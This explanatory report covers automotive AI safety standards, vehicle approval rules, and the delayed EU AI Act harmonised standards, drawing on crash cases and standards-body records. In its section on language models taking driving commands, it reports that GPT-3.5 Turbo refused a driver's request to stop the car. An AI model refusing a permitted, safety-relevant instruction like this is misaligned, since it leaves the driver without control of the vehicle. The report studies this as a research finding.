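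This division lets the committee agree on a general process before it settles how to develop a neural network. The first two parts may therefore not answer the questions ISO/PAS 8800 left open about error limits and particular methods. WG 14 is working on examples separately. It began a Technical Report on 2 June 2026, listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

The new standards will need broader agreement than the PAS did, with little time to reach it. ISO registered them two days after its stricter timetable took effect. If the 36 months run from registration, both must reach approval by October 2029, or October 2030 with the longest extension. ISO/PAS 8800 expires at the end of 2030.

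## Did the standards change what carmakers build, and do they fit newer models?

Carmakers use ISO's documents, and BMW has described how it used them in developing an automated driving system that a regulator approved. There is no evidence that the documents have prevented crashes. They suit a network with one defined task, such as detecting pedestrians, better than a single network that handles all of the driving or a language model that takes spoken commands.

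### How vehicle law uses the standards

ISO's documents are not law, so they get much of their force from vehicle approval rules. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's approvals. According to the European Commission (2025), EU law incorporates these regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules.

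UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver looks away. The manufacturer must show the authority its safety analysis and its safety management system. Under the regulation, the people who assess this evidence should be competent to audit against ISO 26262 and the 2019 SOTIF document. A carmaker can use methods other than ISO's, but it has to explain them to an assessor trained in ISO's.

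Regulation 157 also sets some fixed performance limits. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than:

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second, and the 6 stands for braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 40 km/h, the limit is 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Engineers can check all of this on a test track.

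EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, relies more on the manufacturer's own evidence. Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, calls for a safety management system, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

The UN's newest rules centre on the safety case. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving at level 3 and above: UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the global regulation is only a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

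| Rule | Covers | Main safety evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Fixed tests, plus an audit of the safety analysis and safety management | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Safety concept, safety management system, test results | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Level 3 and above | Safety case and audited safety management system | Adopted by the forum, open to objections until late January 2027 |
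| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Level 3 and above | Largely the same as Regulation 185 | Adopted, with no direct effect in national law |

The rules were expected to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the treaty process for Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

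Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. It must submit a safety case for review by an authority or designated assessor, monitor its vehicles after sale, and report serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft set no single performance figure for vehicles to meet. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise requires a safety argument and leaves the developer to set the performance figure.

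Applying the new rules will take further work. In October 2026 Britain told the UN working group that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions matched no requirement, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. A separate guidance document, sent to the forum in November, advises on what evidence to provide (GlobalAutoRegs). China's delegate told a January session that the country's own regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

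The EU's AI Act adds little to this directly. It leaves vehicle approval under the EU's existing vehicle laws, so most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply to AI in an approved vehicle. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore does not need to follow the AI Act's harmonised standards to get a pedestrian detector approved, although vehicle law could later adopt their content.

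### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate after a vehicle goes on sale. No federal safety standard for automated driving was in force in May 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the US is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the global regulation, but can decline by giving written reasons.

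The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US industry association, set out the industry's objections in *Comments re* (2026), a submission to NHTSA. The Alliance supported the global regulation's adoption at the UN, but it argued that reviewing a safety case before sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to carry out. It added that no country yet has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft expects, and warned that heavy documentation could freeze specifications and slow updates.

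The Alliance objected to the comparison with a human driver for a different reason. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and nobody has defined how well a competent and careful human drives in terms a manufacturer could test. The Alliance would prefer measurable criteria for particular scenarios, but it quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist. Until they do, rejecting outside review of the safety case leaves the manufacturer as the main judge of its own evidence before the vehicle is sold.

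NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year.

### What carmakers have adopted

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by BMW engineers, gives the most detailed account of how a carmaker used the documents. It describes the safety work behind BMW's level 3 traffic-jam system, which drew on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers found that overlaps between the documents duplicated work, and that the boundaries between them could leave gaps in responsibility. For example, ISO 26262 leads a team to consider potholes only if the system's description already includes adapting to bad roads.

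ISO 26262 also assumes that engineers will resolve every error they find. BMW's engineers could not see how to validate a safety concept on that basis, because sensors are noisy and will always miss something. They added their own statistical methods, drawing on practice in nuclear power and aviation. They also avoided the terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality", which they considered misleading at level 3.

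The standards still affected design. For example, the limit on how sharply a lane-keeping system can steer addresses a hazard that requires an ASIL D safety mechanism. The engineers' preference for redundant sensors comes more from their statistical methods than from the ISO standards.

Most other evidence of adoption comes from companies' own statements. The Alliance told NHTSA that manufacturers already meet ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but it was arguing against additional requirements at the time and gave no figures. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, wrote in 2020 that it had drawn on both documents while developing its own methods. The driverless truck company Aurora has published an outline of its safety case that draws on UL 4600, the American standard built around safety cases. Nvidia announced in January 2025 that its operating system for cars conformed to ISO 26262 at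 ASIL D. That claim covers conventional software on which a carmaker can run a neural network, but not how often the network misses a pedestrian.

### When a low grade hides a hazard

A company can apply ISO 26262 correctly and still overlook a learned component, as engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026). They report a persistent belief that a component graded QM, which needs no special measures under ISO 26262, cannot cause a SOTIF hazard either.

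Their example is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and its perception software mistakes that road for the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

The engineers rate this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The ratings add up to 6, which gives QM, and they record no safety goal because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 has no such cut-off, so the engineers must still assess the remaining risk, because the crash could injure someone and the driver might not prevent it. If that risk is too high, they set SOTIF requirements for the system and use ISO/PAS 8800 to turn them into requirements for the AI.

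The engineers then draft such requirements. The software must tell permitted roads from others with at least 99% accuracy and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If confidence falls below 0.80, it must alert the driver and begin slowing the car.

A team using these figures would still have much to settle. Five outputs a second make 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The limit of one false classification in ten hours is far stricter, unless the team counts a whole stretch of road as one classification. The engineers also mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the ten-hour limit allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet that target, other protections would have to stop 999 out of every 1,000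 from causing harm. The engineers present their list as a proof of concept, and it does not show that a product using it would be safe.

### What is known about crashes

Two robotaxi crashes show what can go wrong in safety management, but neither shows whether the ISO documents work. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

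The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety management system at the time. In SOTIF terms, leaving out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks was an insufficiency of specification, and the search for triggering conditions might have exposed it. But ISO did not publish its first SOTIF document until the January after the crash.

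Cruise had more of the formal structure in place and had described a safety management system in a public report in 2022. That system did not ensure that Cruise reported openly after a crash in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent found that the software had misread the collision as a side impact. Regulators did not receive a full account of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its response blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

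There is stronger evidence that Waymo's robotaxis crash less than human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported in December 2024 that, over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than a human benchmark. Because this comparison covers Waymo's whole operation, it cannot separate the effect of any standard from that of Waymo's sensors, choice of routes or own safety methods.

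To measure the effect of a standard, researchers would need to compare similar vehicles whose makers did and did not follow it. They would need crash counts, miles driven, and reliable information about which makers followed the standard. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its crash reporting system for automated and level 2 vehicles, with fewer reporting requirements, but crash reports alone would not be enough for this comparison.

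Near misses could make such a study quicker, since they are much more common than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such warning signs, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Researchers would still have to check whether these measures predict crashes by automated cars, which may follow other vehicles at different distances than human drivers do.

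### One network for the whole drive

Several developers now use "end-to-end" systems, in which one model handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging this approach in ISO 26262. Japan raised the approach with the UN working group in October 2026. It said these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they depend less on detailed maps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan also listed three concerns: people can see little of how the model decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

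ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude end-to-end models, but some of its methods are harder to use on them. In the York example of a stop-sign detector, the team could require the network to find a sign in 95% of frames, then measure whether it did. An end-to-end model might never explicitly output whether there is a stop sign. The team can still test whether the car stops, but if it doesn't, they may be unable to tell whether the model missed the sign or made a bad decision after detecting it.

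The same problem affects the calculations that make testing manageable. BMW's example combined the measured failure rates of three sensors to estimate how often the whole system would miss a pedestrian. If one model merges all the sensor data from the start, there may be no separate rates to combine, and the developer may again need the enormous road tests this approach was meant to avoid. Developers could partly avoid this by adding an independent emergency brake or by training the model to report what it detects, though the reports are useful evidence only if they reflect what the model uses to drive.

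The UN rules apply to end-to-end systems in principle, because they set requirements for how the vehicle drives and do not prescribe its internal design. Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems specific to these systems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then draft amendments. The group's mandate allows for intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs), so any special requirements could be more than two years away.

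### Language models that take driving commands

Large language models raise further difficulties, because their makers did not design them for cars. In a June 2026 paper, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested four of these models. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes the driver's speech and uses a language model to choose a script to control the car. For each model, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking.

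| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Choices that matched simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the language model alone | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 86 metres in 3.1 seconds. The researchers concluded that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for controlling a car. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one setup, since a smaller model might answer faster and a choice of destination can wait a few seconds. But the delay is a serious objection to using any of these four models to steer.

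The last column is harder to interpret because the keyword rules were sometimes wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models produced a change to the left lane. The individual failures are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request to stop. In the Claude run, the speech software produced no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system still selected a move to the left.

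Newer models have replaced all four, and the researchers say that 30 commands can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The lane-change error began in the speech software, so changing the language model would not fix it unless the system also learned to take no action when there was no speech.

The researchers treat the refusal to stop as a failure of value alignment, because the system did not do what the driver intended. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections, in which the researchers identify five measures: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. For a language model, the written specification could be a set of instructions at the start of each conversation. This relies on the model to regulate its own behaviour, so the researchers also look to monitoring and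 the choice of model for protection. In their own safety argument, they found no adequate solution for the monitoring.

A carmaker could avoid this failure with conventional software that recognises "stop" and acts on it without using the language model. That would follow Salay and Czarnecki's old advice to program whatever engineers can fully specify. This approach works less well for a remark such as "the front vehicle is weird", which was also among the 30 commands. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed and the other three models changed lanes, and it is not obvious which response was right.

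### Who can vouch for a bought-in model?

The York and Jaguar Land Rover researchers distinguish between upstream and downstream assurance. Upstream assurance covers the general-purpose model and is mainly the responsibility of the company that trains it. Downstream assurance covers the model's use in a particular vehicle and is the carmaker's responsibility. The training company's tests might show that the model rarely helps with dangerous requests, but not that it stops a car in time. The carmaker can test whether the car stops in time, but may not have access to the training data or the model's inner workings.

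ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to specify their data, look for gaps in it and explain why they chose their type of AI. A carmaker using a closed language model could do this only for its own test data and any extra training, unless the supplier shared its records. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on those models, but it was not written to supply the evidence for a vehicle safety case.

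A model maker's test results may also stop applying once a carmaker trains the model further for driving. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this training changes the model's behaviour and makes the earlier validation obsolete, so the developer has to assess the finished system again. The earlier tests could still help a carmaker choose a model, even if they cannot support the final safety claim.

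Vehicle regulators face a similar division when a technology company supplies the whole driving system. In October 2026 Britain set out how an authority might approve such a system separately from the car, so that the supplier could avoid repeating the assessment for every model. But it warned that the requirements would be difficult to divide, that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

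Updates are another point of disagreement. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to re-approve a modified AI system before they release it, and a draft UN resolution from 2023 recommended that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification (GlobalAutoRegs). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead check how a company manages its data, models and changes, so that they would not have to approve each update. This would suit a developer that retrains its model every few weeks, but authorities would have to trust the company's process without examining each new model.

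ISO's committee has not yet dealt with these questions in detail. The general requirements in its planned successor to ISO/PAS 8800 could cover language models.

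## How are the AI Act's harmonised standards made, and why are they late?

Vehicle approval rules let a carmaker use methods other than ISO's if it can explain them to an assessor. The EU's AI Act gives standards more legal weight. Its high-risk rules apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The provider can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission wanted standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. By late October 2026 it had listed only one, and lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the rest were missing.

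### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Software that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk AI system. Article 15 of the Act requires it to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but lawmakers did not set that level or explain how to measure it. A harmonised standard would give the provider a method. According to the European Commission and the standards bodies, such a standard normally goes through six stages:

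1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies. This is a formal order to write standards for particular parts of a law, and the bodies can decline it.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts fit the Act, but they do not write them.
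3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry of about 12 weeks, in which they collect comments and vote.
4. JTC 21 works through the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the Act.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only at this point.

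The presumption shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the ranking software is too inaccurate. Without the presumption, the provider would have to justify its own approach from the start.

The current order, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. For accuracy, the Commission wants rules under which providers choose a measure, declare the level they achieve and test it reliably. It defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible measure. For example, hiring software could predict past decisions very well and still be bad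 at finding suitable applicants.

Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there. If a standard covered how to measure accuracy but not how to keep it steady over the system's lifetime, the provider would need other evidence that accuracy stays steady.

The Commission also asked for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, which is more than ISO/PAS 8800 offers. But the Commission accepted that standards cannot always consider every intended purpose, and allowed JTC 21 to offer a range of technical options instead. The provider of the ranking software may therefore still have to defend its own accuracy threshold, as the developer of a stop-sign detector does under ISO/PAS 8800.

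### What a provider can do without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can show in other ways that its system complies. It could write its own test plan, borrow from international standards and explain why the result satisfies each article. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who follows JTC 21's work, says this is more complex and costly than following the harmonised standards.

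For a few systems, a missing standard also changes who checks compliance. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring software, assess their own compliance whether or not a standard exists. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they must use an outside assessor (a "notified body"). Smith points to a similar problem with cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment until harmonised standards arrived in 2025.

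When a harmonised standard is late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. This discourages it from stepping in on the most difficult subjects, where it would face the same technical problems as the committee.

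JTC 21 is also writing a guide to how its standards fit together, so that companies can prepare before the standards appear. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative, so following it will not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before Parliament and the member states had agreed on the final law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The EU published the law in July 2024, and CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" that September.

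On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. A public enquiry alone takes about 84 days, and none of the requested drafts had reached that stage, so the deadline was already impossible to meet when the Commission adopted it. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by JTC 21's secretariat for national officials, gives the new deadline as August 2026. That date would have been more realistic, but it does not match the text of the request.

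In the same slides, the committee projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. At the time, the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, so even on that forecast many providers would have had to comply before they had a standard to follow.

### The attempt to speed up

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through public enquiry. In mid-October they adopted two more controversial measures, with the aim of having the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026:

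- Small drafting groups of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

Many committee members objected to handing the drafts to selected experts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from specialists, some of whom thought the decision broke the bodies' own rules. The next day, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several standards projects had written to CEN and CENELEC. They argued that the decision violated the core principles of standardisation and asked for the normal process back.

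CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They said that working groups would still see each draft and that every national member and stakeholder could still comment in the public enquiry. JTC 21's chair then took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the decision, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

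ISO also skips its final vote when a draft needs no technical changes after the main vote. But CEN and CENELEC said that if they skipped theirs, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a reviewer pointed out that a test for accuracy ignores applicants with unusual careers. If enough countries supported the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with that flaw, and providers could then gain a presumption of conformity by following it. The Commission's assessment would be the last chance to catch the problem.

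A different concern is that members of the drafting groups have more influence than members who can only comment on a finished text, particularly if the commenters have little time to respond. The boards answered that the Act needed standards soon. Outside scrutiny of the process has continued, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

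### The first standard, and the state of the others

JTC 21's first finished standard under the request is EN 18286, on quality management systems. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have documented procedures for developing, checking and monitoring their systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for providers in any sector, covering governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle.

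A company that makes software for ranking applicants could use EN 18286 to decide who approves a new version, what records to keep and how to handle complaints after release, and an auditor could check all of this. But a quality management standard covers how the company works and does not set how accurately the software must rank applicants. The legal benefit may also be narrower than "presumption of conformity" suggests. The Commission's request linked the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which cover the AI system itself, so providers need to check the listing decision to see what they gain under Article 17.

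The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission listed it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the listing took effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the listing five days later, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard took exactly a year to go from agreement in the working group to legal effect, including about three months for the Commission's assessment and listing.

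The other requested standards were still under development on 21 October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service. ETUC's newsletter shows how far each had come a year earlier:

| Draft | Main articles of the Act | Stage in November 2025 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Working group still resolving objections to the section on the risk management process | Under development |
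| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | First working draft expected in December | Under development |
| Managing bias | 10 | First working draft expected in December | Under development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | 12 to 14 | New scope approved, drafting in progress | Under development |
| System logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | 12 | Three-month international ballot about to open | Under development |
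| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | New scope approved, drafting in progress | Under development |
| Computer vision | 15 | Committee draft expected that month | Under development |
| Evaluating language processing (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) | 15 | Committee draft out for comment | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | With the Commission for preview before public enquiry | Under development |

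JTC 21 is also working on a framework for conformity assessment under Article 43. Some of these drafts may be much closer to completion than others, because "under development" covers everything from a rough text to one awaiting publication.

A provider will need fewer standards than JTC 21's totals suggest. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has 18 published standards and 35 under development, but most of the published ones are unrelated to the Commission's request. One of them, EN 18274, sets out the skills that professional AI ethicists should have. It went to public enquiry in September 2025, before any of the requested standards did.

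### How lawmakers postponed the rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I | A safety function in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

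The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules would have applied. In its preamble, lawmakers attributed the change to delays in standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have been enough to make the original date workable.

The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but mean that the rules will start even if the standards are late again. If other drafts take as long as EN 18286, working groups must agree on their texts by early December 2026 for the Commission to list the standards by 2 December 2027. Providers would then get the standards on the day they had to comply. This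 forecast is weak because it rests on one example. Drafts that skip the formal vote may move faster, but more technical standards may take longer because they attract more comments.

The delay also affects systems sold after the rules start to apply. A provider that puts its ranking software on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The extra 16 months therefore let more systems onto the market under the old conditions, and some of those systems may stay in use for years.

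Lawmakers also added to the standards bodies' workload. The Commission is to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, and these should build on the AI Act standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish. Lawmakers also decided to write AI requirements for machinery into the sector's own law, as they had already done for vehicles. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on JTC 21's standards.

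The Commission's 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards move at the pace of EN 18286, few could be listed by then. The Commission extended the expiry date when it replaced the 2023 request and could do so again.

### Could international standards have filled the gap?

ISO and IEC published an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Long-standing agreements allow European standards bodies to adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have spared companies that sell worldwide from following two sets of rules, and it might have shortened JTC 21's drafting by years.

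The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management requirement because its goals and definitions do not match the Act's. The main difference is how they define risk. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

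Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects many older applicants. A provider that judges risk by its own objectives might estimate that complaints will cost €50,000 and a correction €200,000, and accept the risk. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the provider nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, so a careful company would notice the problem under either standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

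On this point, ISO 26262 is closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it rates severity by injury to people rather than cost to the carmaker. But the ratings cover only physical injury, and engineers have no equivalent scale for discrimination.

The Commission still allows JTC 21 to use international standards that are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. JTC 21 is relying on ISO and IEC for the drafts on logging and on evaluating language processing. This division is sensible because a format for recording a system's activity can serve many different laws, while a standard for managing risk has to reflect a decision about whose losses matter.

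Cooperation has still been difficult. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* describes a pause in work between the European and international committees. Some experts resent that European countries have a vote in both. The article questions whether the EU can both write its own rules and build consensus with the rest of the world.

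Relying more on ISO would probably not have solved the timing problem. EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote because the Commission would not accept the international standard, was the first to be finished. The ISO-led logging standard was still unfinished in October 2026.

### Weighing the causes of delay

JTC 21's secretariat told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Smith gives similar reasons for the delay and adds a shortage of resources. The standards bodies have reason to prefer explanations that do not blame their own management, but the record supports several of the reasons given.

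Novelty is the best-supported explanation for the delay. The Commission wants the standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as established good practice and not experimental research. Smith argues that the Act calls for standards in some areas where no state of the art exists. The order in which the drafts progressed fits this explanation. Quality management, which companies have practised for decades, came first, and cybersecurity was also relatively advanced in November 2025. Datasets and bias, where experts disagree about what to measure, did not yet have a working draft.

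The broad scope made this worse. The aviation committee limited its first standard to models that stop learning before they enter service. The Commission's request explicitly includes systems that continue to learn after sale, so JTC 21 could not set that problem aside. Its general standards must also work for hiring, medical devices and policing, and protect fundamental rights as well as safety. The request did not cover general-purpose models, for which the Commission had still not requested any standards by October 2026.

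It is harder to tell how much the need for consensus delayed the standards. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen, and reports heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance. Those disputes must have taken time. Yet a working group of the same committee agreed unanimously on EN 18286, which suggests that size alone does not prevent agreement. People may find it harder to agree when there is little evidence to settle the argument. The October 2025 measures offer a rough test, since they were designed to reduce the time spent on consensus. A year later, the six delayed drafts were still unfinished, so either consensus was not the main obstacle or the measures were too weak or too late to remove it.

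The evidence on resources is mixed. The Commission has funded both the standards bodies and individual experts, but new members still need time to learn how to draft standards. JTC 21 also spent some effort on work nobody had requested for the Act, such as the standard on AI ethicists. The boards evidently considered this a problem, because they stopped new projects of that kind.

Of the explanations for the delay, late guidance from the Commission places the most responsibility outside the committee. JTC 21 worked for 14 months from a request based on a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. In slides from 2024, the European Commission planned an updated request for that year, but it did not adopt one until June 2025. In October 2024, 17 months after the first request, the Commission's research centre, JRC, published a brief on what the standards should look like. All this could have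 caused drafters to wait or rewrite. But the Commission says the scope and technical content of the two requests should be the same, and its officials attended the meetings throughout. Late guidance probably explains less of the delay after July 2024, when the final law was available.

The Commission also allowed little time. Its 2023 request gave the committee 23 months for all ten areas. EN 18286 took almost 38 months from that request to adoption, about the same as the 39 months ISO needed for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers a single industry and needed only a simple majority. Late standards are common even in subjects much older than AI. Smith mentions medical devices, machinery and cement, where the revision of one European standard has taken more than a decade.

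## How far has industry shaped the automotive and the AI Act standards?

Companies do much of the work on both sets of standards, but outsiders can rarely trace a clause to a particular company. The clearest automotive link is between a white paper that eleven companies published in 2019 and two later ISO documents on automated driving. In JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's standards, large technology companies reportedly pushed for an international standard on AI management but did not succeed.

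### From a company white paper to ISO

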